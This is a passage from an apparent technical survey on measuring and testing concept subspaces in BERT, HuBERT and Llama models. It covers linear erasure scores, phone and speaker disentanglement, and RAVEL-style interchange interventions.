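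### Which claims the scores support

The scores are good evidence that more than one subspace can have high retention. MLR and COV both use an orthogonal projection, and both produce a gender line that retains about 99% accuracy in the original BERT. If the two lines were the same, deleting them would leave the same complement and therefore the same leakage. Leakage is 98.7% for one method and 58.6% for the other, so the lines must differ.

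A two-coordinate example shows how this can happen without a dedicated second copy of gender in the model. Suppose the activations are (Y + n₁, Y + n₂), where Y is +1 or −1 and n₁ and n₂ are small, independent noise terms with the same variance. The horizontal axis, the vertical axis and the diagonal (1, 1) each retain Y almost perfectly. Deleting either axis leaves the other, from which a probe can still read Y. But deleting the diagonal leaves only the difference between the noise terms, which contains no information about Y.

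In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments on BERT, deleting the weight direction of one gender probe lowered gender accuracy only from 99.32% to 98.98%. INLP repeats this step with new probes. After it had removed 100 directions, gender accuracy was down to 53.21%, but profession accuracy had also fallen, from 79.14% to 71.94%. RLACE lowered gender accuracy to 52.48% by removing a single direction, and left profession accuracy at 78.86%. The long series of successful probes showed only that many directions can reveal gender, though earlier work had taken it as a sign that gender needs many dimensions.

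This matters for research on the geometry of concepts, such as whether subspaces for parts of speech form a hierarchy. Naowarat and colleagues point out that such studies usually find their subspaces with methods that aim for high retention. An angle or distance measured in one of these subspaces may differ in another subspace that predicts the concept equally well. They recommend also checking leakage before drawing conclusions about structure. Low leakage constrains the subspace more than high retention does, because any linear edit that hides gender completely must remove the line between the two class averages.

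Gender and profession overlap in BERT's CLS vectors, but the measured amount depends on the estimator. Purity for the profession subspace ranges from 0.8% to 26.6% for the same model and data. A claim such as "BERT's profession subspace is 26.6% pure against gender" is therefore incomplete without the estimator and the label ceiling.

The scores don't support claims about fairness. Ravfogel and colleagues measured how often a classifier correctly identified the profession of women and of men in each profession, and reported the typical gap between the two rates. In the fine-tuned model, removing RLACE's single direction cut gender accuracy from 96.89% to 54.59%, close to the baseline, but the gap only fell from 0.123 to 0.117.

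## Reading the scores: phones and speakers in speech models

Gender and profession are correlated in the biographies, which limited how well any BERT subspace could score. Phones and speakers are much closer to independent, because everyone who reads an English audiobook aloud produces roughly the same sounds in similar proportions. Liu and colleagues argued that a model trained to predict speech should therefore represent phones and speakers in orthogonal subspaces, and several studies have since found geometric evidence for this. Naowarat and colleagues measured purity and interference in HuBERT, which confirmed part of the claim and exposed a weakness in the earlier evidence.

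### The evidence for orthogonality

Liu and colleagues found directions for 39 phones the same way they found speaker directions, by applying principal component analysis (PCA) to the averages. PCA finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They then compared each of the top 20 speaker directions in their largest model with the phone direction most similar to it. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel), the similarity averaged 0.13 and never exceeded 0.26.

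Random directions would score about as low. In that model's 512 dimensions, the closest of 39 random directions to any given direction has a similarity of about 0.11. But real activations do not fill the space evenly, so a model's speaker and phone directions may overlap more than random directions would. In an untrained copy of the model, the top two speaker directions lined up strongly with the top two phone directions.

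Liu and colleagues also averaged the activations for each combination of speaker and phone. Of the 13 directions along which these averages varied most, ten matched only phone directions, one matched only a speaker direction, and two matched both. Differences between speakers are therefore small compared with differences between phones.

A table of similarities is hard to summarise, and it gives minor directions the same weight as major ones. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, proposed a single number instead, the cumulative residual variance (CRV). The CRV of phones with respect to speakers is computed as follows:

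1. Average the activations for each phone and for each speaker.
2. Apply PCA to the speaker averages. This gives directions v₁, v₂, … in order of importance, and the share λ_k of the speaker variance that each one explains.
3. Project v₁ out of the phone averages, and record the share r₁ of the phone variance that remains.
4. Project out v₂ as well and record r₂, then continue through the remaining directions.
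5. Plot the phone variance that remains against the speaker variance removed so far, and take the area under the curve.

The area equals λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + …, and it is 1 if the two sets of directions are orthogonal. Suppose v₁ explains 80% of the speaker variance and v₂ the other 20%, while the phone averages have 10% of their variance along v₁ and 50% along v₂. Then r₁ = 0.9 and r₂ = 0.4, so the CRV is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. If the two phone shares were swapped, r₁ would be 0.5 and the CRV would fall to 0.48, because more of the phone variance would lie along the main speaker direction.

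Mohamed and colleagues found high CRV in all six trained models they tested, including HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. In the five Transformer models, phone probes tended to be most accurate in the layers where phones overlapped least with speakers, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.78. Phone accuracy correlated more strongly with how evenly the phone averages spread across dimensions (0.69 to 0.90). Speaker accuracy did not correlate significantly with orthogonality in any individual model.

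Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, extended the test to other languages and to lexical tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish words in languages such as Mandarin. They used wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese, and tested each model on all four languages and Thai. Phones and speakers were largely orthogonal throughout, while tones overlapped slightly more with both.

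The overlap between tones and phones was smallest in Mandarin, larger in Vietnamese and largest in Thai. The dependence between a syllable's tone and its final consonant followed the same order, at 0.002 in Mandarin, 0.134 in Vietnamese and 0.179 in Thai on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1. This fits the idea that models use orthogonal subspaces for independent properties, but it is weak evidence, since three languages would fall in the same order by chance one time in six.

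### Why orthogonal directions can be impure

Two concepts can look almost perfectly orthogonal by these measures even if the subspace for one of them reveals the other completely. Suppose that phone and speaker are independent, that each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the activation is

(10 × phone, phone + 0.5 × speaker)

The phone averages are (10, 1) and (−10, −1), and the speaker averages are (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). The similarity between the phone and speaker directions is only 0.10, and the CRV of phones with respect to speakers is 0.99.

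CPCA, the estimator in all these studies, takes the vertical axis as the speaker subspace. The coordinate on that axis is 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.5, and its sign always matches the phone. A phone probe inside the speaker subspace makes no mistakes, so purity is 0%, the worst possible score. A linear speaker probe gets only three of the four cases right. Deleting the axis leaves 10 × phone, so interference is also 0%, the best possible score.

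CRV is high because only 1% of the phone variance lies along the speaker direction. The amount of phone variance elsewhere doesn't affect a probe confined to that direction. The probe can distinguish phones if the phone differences along that direction are large relative to all other variation along it, and in this example they are twice as large as the speaker differences.

LEACE deletes the same axis but reads a different direction. It subtracts a tenth of the first coordinate from the second, which leaves exactly 0.5 × speaker. Its retention is 100% and its purity is 50%, the best possible purity score. CRV is therefore closer to a measure of interference, as Naowarat and colleagues note, so a high value does not establish purity.

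### The phone subspace in HuBERT

Naowarat and colleagues tested single frames from layer 11 of HuBERT, the best layer for phonetic tasks. The speech came from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. They estimated the subspaces from 5 hours of speech by 40 people, then trained and tested the probes on speech from 40 other people. All scores are percentages.

| Phone subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
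|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 7.8 | 87.8 | 20.1 | 97.3 |
| Random | 57.9 | 87.6 | 92.5 | 22.5 |
| MLR | 87.0 | 85.6 | 93.1 | 22.6 |
| LDA | 82.5 | 86.0 | 94.6 | 22.0 |
| CPCA | 76.6 | 29.6 | 94.6 | 21.1 |
| COV | 76.6 | 29.6 | 94.8 | 21.1 |
| LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 94.3 | 21.2 |
| Best case | 87.8 | 7.8 | 97.3 | 20.1 |

LEACE's phone subspace keeps most of the phone information but little about the speaker. A probe applied to this subspace identifies the speaker 5.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% for always guessing the most common speaker.

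The purity score is weak evidence that the phone directions are separate from speaker information, because random directions reach 92.5%. Speaker information is spread thinly across HuBERT's activations, so almost any 39 directions would score high. Interference is slightly better evidence. Deleting random directions raises speaker error from 20.1% to 22.5%, while deleting LEACE's phone directions raises it only to 21.2%. The phone directions therefore seem to contain less speaker information than random ones.

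Naowarat and colleagues describe phone containment as strong, but the leakage of 29.6% is nearly four times the majority baseline. A shortage of frames is unlikely to be the cause, since 5 hours of speech contains about 900,000 frames. More probably, a phone's average activation varies between speakers, so the averages for 40 people do not quite fit 40 others. Estimating the phone subspace from more speakers would test this explanation.

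### The speaker subspace in HuBERT

| Speaker subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 2.7 | 79.9 | 12.2 | 92.2 |
| Random | 7.5 | 77.4 | 42.3 | 12.4 |
| MLR | 47.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 | 12.4 |
| LDA | 48.8 | 63.6 | 88.3 | 12.4 |
| CPCA | 18.1 | 54.3 | 38.7 | 12.5 |
| COV | 18.0 | 54.4 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| LEACE | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| Best case | 79.9 | 2.7 | 92.2 | 12.2 |

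A probe inside CPCA's speaker subspace identifies the phone 61.3% of the time but the speaker only 18.1% of the time. The subspace's purity is 38.7%, slightly worse than that of random directions. Yet deleting it raises phone error only from 12.2% to 12.5%, the same pattern as in the two-coordinate example.

The earlier studies were therefore right that deleting these directions does little harm to phone information. But their geometric evidence did not show that the directions represent only the speaker, and in HuBERT the directions also represent other information.

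LEACE's purity of 88.3% is much better evidence that speaker information can be separated from phone information. On the 0-to-1 scale used for BERT, that purity is 0.95, compared with 0.38 for random directions and 0.33 for CPCA.

However, none of the estimators finds a subspace that contains speaker information well. Speaker accuracy is 48.9% in LEACE's subspace, compared with 79.9% in the full space, and deleting the subspace still leaves 54.4%. The low interference is therefore weaker evidence of disentanglement than it seems, as with MLR's profession subspace in BERT.

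### New speakers and larger subspaces

Containment could be poor because 40 dimensions are too few for 40 voices, or because the directions suit only the voices used to find them. When Naowarat and colleagues re-estimated the LEACE subspace from the probes' own training data, retention rose from 48.9% to 75.6%, so 40 dimensions are nearly enough for 40 known voices. Leakage fell to the 2.7% baseline, as LEACE guarantees when the subspace and the probes are fitted to the same data.

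They then estimated the subspace from 1,172 speakers. Differences among that many speaker averages can fill all 768 dimensions, and deleting every dimension would remove the phone information too. LEACE therefore no longer determines a useful size for the subspace, and the researcher has to choose how many dimensions to remove.

| Speakers used | Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
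|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| 1,172 | 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 1,172 | 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 1,172 | 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
| 1,172 | 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 1,172 | 400 | 76.7 | 8.7 | 44.9 | 15.2 |
| 1,172 | 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 1,172 | 600 | 78.3 | 5.3 | 19.0 | 21.3 |
| 1,172 | 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |

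Using more speakers helps even when the subspace stays the same size. Adding dimensions lowers leakage, and at first it barely raises phone error. Going from 40 to 100 dimensions lowers leakage by 15.9 points and raises phone error by 0.2 points, while going from 100 to 500 lowers leakage by 16.9 points and raises phone error by 4.5 points. Naowarat and colleagues describe interference as low up to 500 dimensions, but the phone error there is 17.1%, which is 40% more mistakes than the 12.2% in the full space.

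Purity falls much faster, from 89.0% at 40 dimensions to 30.2% at 500. Some of this drop is expected from the larger size alone. Even 40 random directions have a purity of only 42.3%, so LEACE's 400-dimensional subspace reveals slightly less about phones than a random subspace a tenth of its size. Random subspaces of 100 to 700 dimensions would be a fairer comparison, but Naowarat and colleagues do not report any. They compare the trade-off to one found with RAVEL, a benchmark for editing concepts inside language models.

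Liu and colleagues had already seen a milder version of the problem. They got the 82.3% speaker error by deleting a subspace estimated on the same 40 speakers. When they instead used a 57-dimensional subspace estimated from 251 other speakers, the error in the same model rose only to 65.5%. Subtracting each recording's average activation from all its frames is simpler and needs no speaker labels, and it raised the error to 69.0%.

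Deleting the subspace still improved sound recognition more than subtracting the average did. In one test, a model had to decide which of two three-phone sequences matched a third spoken by someone else. The error rate was 4.11% originally, 4.03% after subtracting the average and 3.80% after deleting the subspace. Deleting more than about 50 dimensions removed little additional speaker information and began to raise the error rate.

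### Other layers and models

Naowarat and colleagues repeated the LEACE test at every layer of HuBERT, again using 40 speakers to estimate the subspace. They found no layer where the subspace was well contained, with both high speaker retention and low leakage. Both were higher in the early layers and lower in the middle layers.

Disentanglement was more consistent. Interference and purity both stayed close to their best values in every layer for both concepts, except that purity dropped slightly for the phone subspace in the early layers, where speaker information is easiest to read.

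Taking activations from the final layers of a model does not reliably avoid speaker information. It works to some extent for wav2vec 2.0, whose later layers Mohamed and colleagues found to be worse for identifying speakers than those of an untrained model. But Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, probed 11 speech models and found that in larger ones, speaker information becomes easier to read again in the deep layers.

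### Neighbouring phones and word timing

Claims about finer structure in speech models often rest on the same kind of geometric evidence. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* tests whether one frame represents the previous, current and next phones separately. The direction for "the previous phone is voiced" is the average frame after a voiced phone minus the average frame after an unvoiced one. The paper computes directions this way for eight properties at each of five positions, from two phones back to two phones ahead.

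Directions for the same position were more similar to each other than directions for different positions in every layer of the three models tested. The frames also switched from matching the "next phone" direction to matching the "current phone" direction at about the point where human annotators had marked the boundary between two phones. This is good evidence that the models encode position.

The low similarities do not show that each position's subspace is pure, for the same reason as with CPCA's speaker subspace. One could test purity by estimating a subspace for the current phone and training a probe inside it to predict the previous phone. The result would need a correction for correlated labels, because some phones rarely follow others.

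Work on word timing gives another reason to test individual frames as well as averages. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory*, studied a plane in which HuBERT's average activation moves around a rough circle from the start of a word to its end. They predicted a word boundary each time the activations completed a circle and scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted boundaries that are correct with the share of true boundaries found. The plane found by LEACE scored 64.3% and the one found by CPCA scored 48.0%.

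An untrained HuBERT also produced roughly circular averages. But its LEACE plane was nearly useless for finding boundaries in individual recordings, scoring 16.5%, compared with 66.0% for the trained model on the same recordings. Averages can therefore form a neat shape that is a poor guide to individual words.

### Gender, accent and emotion

Purity and interference are misleading when the target concept is the speaker, because a speaker's gender and native language stay the same across frames. The average activation for women is a weighted average of the individual women's averages, so if LEACE gives every speaker the same average, women and men must have the same average too. A linear probe then cannot recover gender from that data, regardless of how the model represented it.

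A subspace that identifies every speaker also identifies every speaker's gender, so a perfect speaker subspace can have a purity of 0% against gender. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same problem in models of brain recordings. Erasing a patient's identity also erases any diagnosis that stays constant for that patient, so the study treats the loss caused by erasure as undefined in those cases. A fairer test of a speaker subspace uses a concept that varies within each speaker, such as phone or emotion.

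Probes for such fixed traits also need new speakers in the test set. In *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for gender, age, dialect, ethnicity and native-speaker status. At first the probes did far better on the training speakers than on new ones, because they had memorised which voices belonged to which group. The researchers fixed this by restricting the probe to five dimensions and training those dimensions not to identify individual speakers.

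After the models were fine-tuned to transcribe speech, gender and age became harder to detect in the later layers, while dialect and native-speaker status remained detectable. Herron and colleagues also fine-tuned models against an adversary that tried to identify the speaker. This hid more of the information about gender and age but had little effect on dialect or native-speaker status. Removing speaker identity this way may therefore leave information about a person's accent in the model.

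Herron and colleagues suggest that the adversary pushed gender and native-speaker status into directions orthogonal to speaker identity. Their evidence is that the main directions for these traits no longer lined up with the main speaker direction. But the training may have changed only the speaker directions, which would produce the same result. They find the gender result puzzling because gender had also become harder to detect.

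Voice synthesis allows a more direct test of whether an edit affects other properties. Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, applied PCA to WavLM activations averaged over whole recordings. The top direction was associated with both pitch and gender. They moved every frame along this direction and converted the result back into sound. They could set average pitch anywhere between 100 and 300 Hz, while loudness changed by about 5 decibels. They call such edits isolated, although 5 decibels is roughly a threefold change in sound power.

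Removing a speaker's typical pitch still leaves some pitch information. *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces* (Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper, 2026) splits WavLM's activations into a part that changes over time and a part that is fixed for each speaker, and finds pitch in both. This makes sense because people differ in their usual pitch and also raise and lower it as they talk.

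Emotion changes within a speaker, but emotion recognition is easy to disrupt by accident. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) applied LEACE inside two language models that accept speech, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Both became worse at recognising emotion when acoustic information was erased, but also when random directions were erased. Without the random control, the drop would have looked like evidence that the models rely on the erased acoustic information.

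### What to do when removing speaker identity

Removing about 100 dimensions estimated from many speakers is a reasonable way to get cleaner input for a speech recogniser. In HuBERT, this lowers single-frame speaker accuracy from about 80% to 23.8% and raises phone error by only 0.4 points. Subtracting each recording's average is worth trying first, since it needs no labels.

A phone probe detects only damage to phones. *Eta-WavLM*, which proposes another linear method for removing speaker identity, states that such removal often degrades other components of speech. For Mandarin or Thai, tests should also cover tones, which Gubian and colleagues found overlap with speakers more than phones do.

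LEACE or LDA with a small subspace is the better choice for keeping the speaker part, for example to recognise a speaker whatever they say. CPCA's subspace would mostly keep information about the words.

None of these results is good enough for anonymity. Even with 500 dimensions removed, a linear probe identifies the speaker from a single 20-millisecond frame 6.9% of the time, about two and a half times the baseline. A real attacker would have whole recordings, with 50 frames per second. Averaging over a recording cancels much of the variation between phones and keeps what is constant in the voice. On unedited activations averaged this way, Herron and colleagues' probes identified more than 1,000 speakers almost perfectly.

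A serious privacy test would therefore use whole recordings, include non-linear probes, and estimate the subspace from speakers other than those being protected. If the speakers are known in advance, estimating the subspace from their own voices should remove much more speaker information. The test should then train the attacker's probe on separate recordings of the same people, because LEACE's guarantee does not cover those.

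## Testing a subspace by changing a language model's answers

Probes show what information can be read from a subspace, but the model may not use that information. In a language model that completes sentences, researchers can check whether it does by replacing the contents of the subspace in the middle of a run and seeing which of the model's answers change.

### Paris, Tokyo and the interchange intervention

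*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu et al., 2024) is a benchmark of this kind that later work has reused several times. It covers 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations, all called entities. Each type of entity has four to six attributes. For a city, these are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. Each attribute is a concept, and its value for a given entity is the label.

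To test a subspace for "continent" with projection P, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "Tokyo is a large city", and save the activation h′ at the last word piece of "Tokyo".
2. Run the model on a base prompt, "Paris is in the continent of", and stop at the activation h at the last word piece of "Paris".
3. Replace h with (I − P)h + Ph′, which keeps everything outside the subspace and takes the inside from Tokyo.
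4. Let the model finish the sentence.

If the model now answers "Asia" instead of "Europe", the subspace encodes the continent. The researcher then makes the same swap with the base prompt "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French". If it changes to "Japanese", the subspace also encodes the language.

This operation is called an interchange intervention. Its advantage over adding noise or setting the subspace to zero is that the model produces the subspace's new contents for some input. However, there may be no input for which it produces Tokyo's contents together with Paris's complement.

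Let II(x, x′) be the model's answer to base prompt x after a swap from source prompt x′, and let x_A be a prompt that asks for attribute A. For a target attribute A and n other attributes A*, the scores are:

- Cause = share of pairs for which II(x_A, x′) is the source entity's value of A
- Iso = (1/n) Σ_A* (share of pairs for which II(x_A*, x′) is the base entity's value of A*)
- Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

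Huang and colleagues average the last score over attributes and then over the five entity types. They first discard entities and prompts that the model handles badly, since a swap cannot reveal much about a fact the model doesn't know. For the 2023 language model Llama2-7B, this left 2,800 entities, and 94% to 97% of its answers were correct before any swap.

The benchmark divides the data in two ways. The entity split tests new cities in prompt templates used in training, while the context split tests new templates with cities used in training. Each split uses half of the entities or templates for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for testing.

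Linear probes show how different the two splits are. At layer 7 of Llama2-7B, a probe predicted the continent of unseen cities with 96% accuracy, their country with 78% and their latitude with only 18%. On the context split, it predicted all three almost perfectly, presumably because it could identify each city and had already been trained on that city's labels. A purity test on cities seen in training would therefore be misleading, because any subspace that identifies a city also reveals all its attributes, just as a subspace that identifies a speaker reveals the speaker's gender.

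### Finding a subspace from the model's answers

Distributed alignment search (DAS), a 2023 method, uses swaps to both find and test a subspace. It starts with k random perpendicular unit vectors at a chosen layer. It swaps the part of the activation along those vectors between two prompts and computes a loss that is low when the model gives a high probability to the source entity's value. Gradient descent then adjusts the vectors to lower the loss, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

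Ordinary DAS rewards a subspace only for changing the target attribute. A subspace that turned Paris into Tokyo in every respect would satisfy it. Huang and colleagues therefore added a second kind of training example, in which the prompt asks for another attribute and the correct answer is the base entity's. Their multi-task DAS minimises

L = L_Cause(A) + (1/n) Σ_A* L_Iso(A*)

where L_Iso is low when the model keeps its original answer.

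They compared it with seven alternatives on Llama2-7B. Each swap took place at the last word piece of the entity's name. The scores below are Disentangle percentages:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| RLACE | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Learned mask over neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
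| Learned mask, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. A learned mask selects which neurons (individual entries of the activation vector) to swap.

### Why 50% is a poor score

Making no intervention would score nearly 50% on this scale. With an empty subspace, the model keeps its original answers, so Iso is about 95% and Cause is close to 0% when the two entities have different values. The sparse autoencoder and RLACE therefore did about as well as no intervention. Both still did better than replacing the whole activation, which cannot score above 50% on such pairs because one answer cannot match both cities. Its score of 40% implies that about a fifth of the answers matched neither city.

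The average of Cause and Iso can also hide a near-total failure to change the target attribute. On unseen verbs, multi-task DAS had an Iso of 90.2% but a Cause of only 8.8%. Its average of 49.5% was close to ordinary DAS's 51.8%, even though ordinary DAS had a Cause of 52.3%. Reporting Cause and Iso separately reveals this failure, just as reporting retention reveals when a subspace is pure only because it contains no information.

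For cities, multi-task training improved the country subspace overall. On unseen cities, it raised Iso from 30.1% with ordinary DAS to 82.7%, but lowered Cause from 83.8% to 65.6%.

A larger subspace generally raises Cause and lowers Iso. Huang and colleagues varied its size from about 1% to 50% of the available dimensions. Multi-task DAS scored well with about 4% of the dimensions, but for most attributes it had its best average with 512 or 2,048 of the 4,096. The HuBERT speaker subspace showed a similar trade-off.

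The Iso of the multi-task country subspace also depended on the layer, rising from about 50% at layer 8 to about 80% at layer 16. A poor score at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model never separates two attributes. The test may also miss information held at other words, because the swaps applied only to the end of the entity's name.

### Attributes that resist separation

Country and language remained entangled even after multi-task training, and so did latitude and longitude. These pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods, so a quirk of one training objective is unlikely to be the cause.

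The interference between country and language may come from correlated facts, because a country usually determines its main language. If a model works out the language from the country, a country swap has to change both answers. Latitude and longitude need a different explanation, since Huang and colleagues chose them as a weakly correlated pair. Both answers are numbers, so the model may use shared directions for numerical answers, or it may represent a city's location as a whole.

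With ordinary DAS, swapping the continent subspace also changed the model's time-zone answer to the source city's 62% of the time. Many time-zone labels begin with a continent's name, as in "Europe/Moscow", so the same information helps produce both answers.

Iso is a demanding test when one attribute determines another. After an ideal country swap from Tokyo to Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. The model can do this if it stores the continent separately, but not if it infers the continent from the country. A purity probe would fail the subspace in both cases, because the country information in the subspace also determines the continent.

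### Why Iso is closer to purity than to interference

Iso and interference both concern how an edit affects other concepts, but they aren't direct counterparts because a swap brings in new information, while erasure only removes information.

With P = ABᵀ, the swap adds ABᵀ(h′ − h) to the base activation, so everything that comes from Tokyo passes through the K numbers Bᵀh′. A purity probe receives the same K numbers. The swap can reliably make the model answer "Japanese" only if these numbers contain information about the source's language, which the model may then use.

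An interference test can miss this problem when the activations contain a second copy of the other concept. In the earlier example with activations (Y, Y′, Y′), erasing the subspace for Y leaves the last copy of Y′ untouched. Swapping the subspace copies the source's Y′ into the second coordinate. A model that reads Y′ from that coordinate will then give the source's answer, which lowers Iso. This risk is reflected in the purity score of 0% but not in the interference score of 0%.

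Iso does not match purity exactly, because the model may not use information that a probe can find. If the model in this example reads Y′ only from the third coordinate, Iso is perfect even though purity is at its worst.

Iso can also fall when purity is perfect. In the earlier example with activations (Y′ + N, N), where N is noise, suppose the model computes Y′ by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. An orthogonal swap replaces the second coordinate with one from another input, whose noise doesn't cancel the noise in the first coordinate. With randomly paired inputs, the model's answer for Y′ would be wrong about 41% of the time, even though the swapped coordinate contains no information about Y′. Measuring interference would reveal this problem.

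The wrong answers help distinguish the two kinds of failure. If a continent swap makes the model say that people in Paris speak Japanese, the swap probably carried over the source city's language. If the model says "German" instead, the edit probably damaged the activation. Iso counts both as the same error. The 62% time-zone figure is closer to purity than Iso is, because it counts only changes to the source city's value.

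The Cause score combines aspects of retention and leakage. It is high only if the subspace contains the source's value and the base value left outside the subspace doesn't override it. A low score could therefore mean either that the subspace lacks the concept or that the model is using another copy of it.

### How the tests compare

| | Probe tests | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the activation | Keep only the subspace, or erase it | Swap the subspace's contents with those from another input |
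| Evidence | Accuracy of newly trained probes | The model's own answers |
| Data needed | Inputs labelled for both concepts | Pairs of prompts with known answers for every attribute |
| Suitable models | Any model with accessible activations, including BERT and HuBERT | Models that generate answers and know the facts |
| Second copy of the other concept outside the subspace | Keeps interference low but doesn't improve purity | Protects Iso only if the model uses that copy |
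| Empty subspace | Best purity and interference, worst retention | Iso near 100%, Cause near 0% |
| Main blind spot | The model may not use what a probe finds | Information may be present but have no effect on the tested answers |

The right test depends on how someone plans to use the subspace. An engineer who wants to edit a chatbot's answers needs to test how changing the subspace affects those answers. An employer who plans to train a new classifier on a profession subspace needs the subspace to be pure, because the classifier could use gender information that the original model ignores. RAVEL could miss that information because it tests only the original model's answers.

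RAVEL also takes more work to adapt to a new concept than a probe test, which needs only labels. A researcher who wants to test profession against gender with RAVEL needs prompts that reliably make the model state each one, and pairs of people for whom the correct answers differ.

### Higher scores since 2024

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automated two choices that DAS users had made by hand: which word pieces to swap, and which subspace to use for each concept. It trains a second network that receives a description of the concept, such as "the country of a city", and has access to the language model's activations for both prompts. This network pairs up word pieces from the two prompts. To choose the subspace, it produces a vector v and reflects a fixed set of directions using the matrix I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv), which keeps the directions perpendicular to one another.

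On Llama3-8B, HyperDAS scored 84.7% with a separate network for each entity type and 80.7% with a single network for all types, compared with 76.0% for multi-task DAS. Training HyperDAS on the country attribute took about 2.4 times as much computation as training multi-task DAS. The vectors v for latitude and longitude were very similar, which fits the earlier difficulty in separating the two attributes.

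Such a powerful method might insert an answer instead of finding the one the model uses. For example, the second network could check which attribute the prompt asks for and swap only when that attribute matches the target, which would earn a high score without isolating anything. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the attribute words in the base prompt from the second network.

Another reason for some doubt is that the 84.7% version could treat the two prompts differently, and it often moved information from the last piece of one entity's name into the second-to-last piece of the other's. A symmetric version, trained to treat both prompts alike, scored 76.9%, barely above multi-task DAS. Most of the difference came from verbs, and the symmetric version was slightly better for cities. When a single symmetric network handled all five entity types, it changed the target attribute only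 about 12% of the time on average, but its Disentangle score was still 54.8%.

HyperDAS also has no fixed subspace for each concept, because v depends on the prompts. A purity test would have to train its probe on a projection that changes from one pair of prompts to the next, so the probe scores defined for a fixed P do not apply directly.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has one track for finding the components behind a behaviour and another for finding where a model represents a variable. The second track includes part of RAVEL, using the country, continent and language of cities. Half of the base prompts for this task are about the target attribute and half are about another, so the single accuracy score gives equal weight to changing the target attribute and preserving others, as Disentangle does.

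A shared task later in 2025 invited new entries. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered the variable track, with two extensions of DAS. One adds a small neural network during training, and the other adds only a simple non-linear function.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activation space into thousands of regions without using concept labels. They used a mixture of factor analyzers, which gives each region a centre and ten local directions of variation. A learned mask then selects the centres and directions that matter for each attribute.

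The table gives accuracy at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B, in percent:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Mask over sparse autoencoder features | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Mask over neurons | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 82 | 63 | 67 |
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| DAS with a simple non-linear function | 89 | 79 | 79 |
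| DAS with a small neural network | 89 | 78 | 79 |

The extensions of DAS raised accuracy on country by 14 to 15 points. The simpler extension did as well as the neural network, since a one-point gap is noise with 1,000 test examples. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible non-linear method can find variables that the model doesn't have, and they call for more checks. The same concern led probing researchers to use random labels as a control.

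Shafran and colleagues' comparison with DAS is close but not quite even, because they scored their own method on MIB's validation data and took the other scores from Mueller and colleagues. They also left out the shared-task entries, which scored higher on all three attributes. Their result is more impressive against sparse autoencoders, which also learn features without concept labels. In the smaller Gemma-2 2B, the centres alone did about as well as the full method on all three attributes. Much of the information about a city's location and language therefore seems to lie in which region its activation occupies.

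Scores from Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and MIB are not directly comparable, because the models, attributes and test examples differ. The improvements within each comparison are clear, but the increase from 60.1% in 2024 to 84.7% in 2025 is partly due to a different model.

### Probe-based relatives in SAEBench

SAEBench is a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders. Researchers hope that each of an autoencoder's features, called latents, corresponds to one concept. The suite includes a version of RAVEL and two measures that are closer to interference, because both involve erasing something and then checking probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes and audits all three.

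Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether an autoencoder separates classes within one concept. One version uses four professions from the biographies:

1. Train a probe for each profession.
2. Find the N latents whose removal most damages the probe for one profession, such as nurse.
3. Set those latents to zero and measure the accuracy each probe loses.
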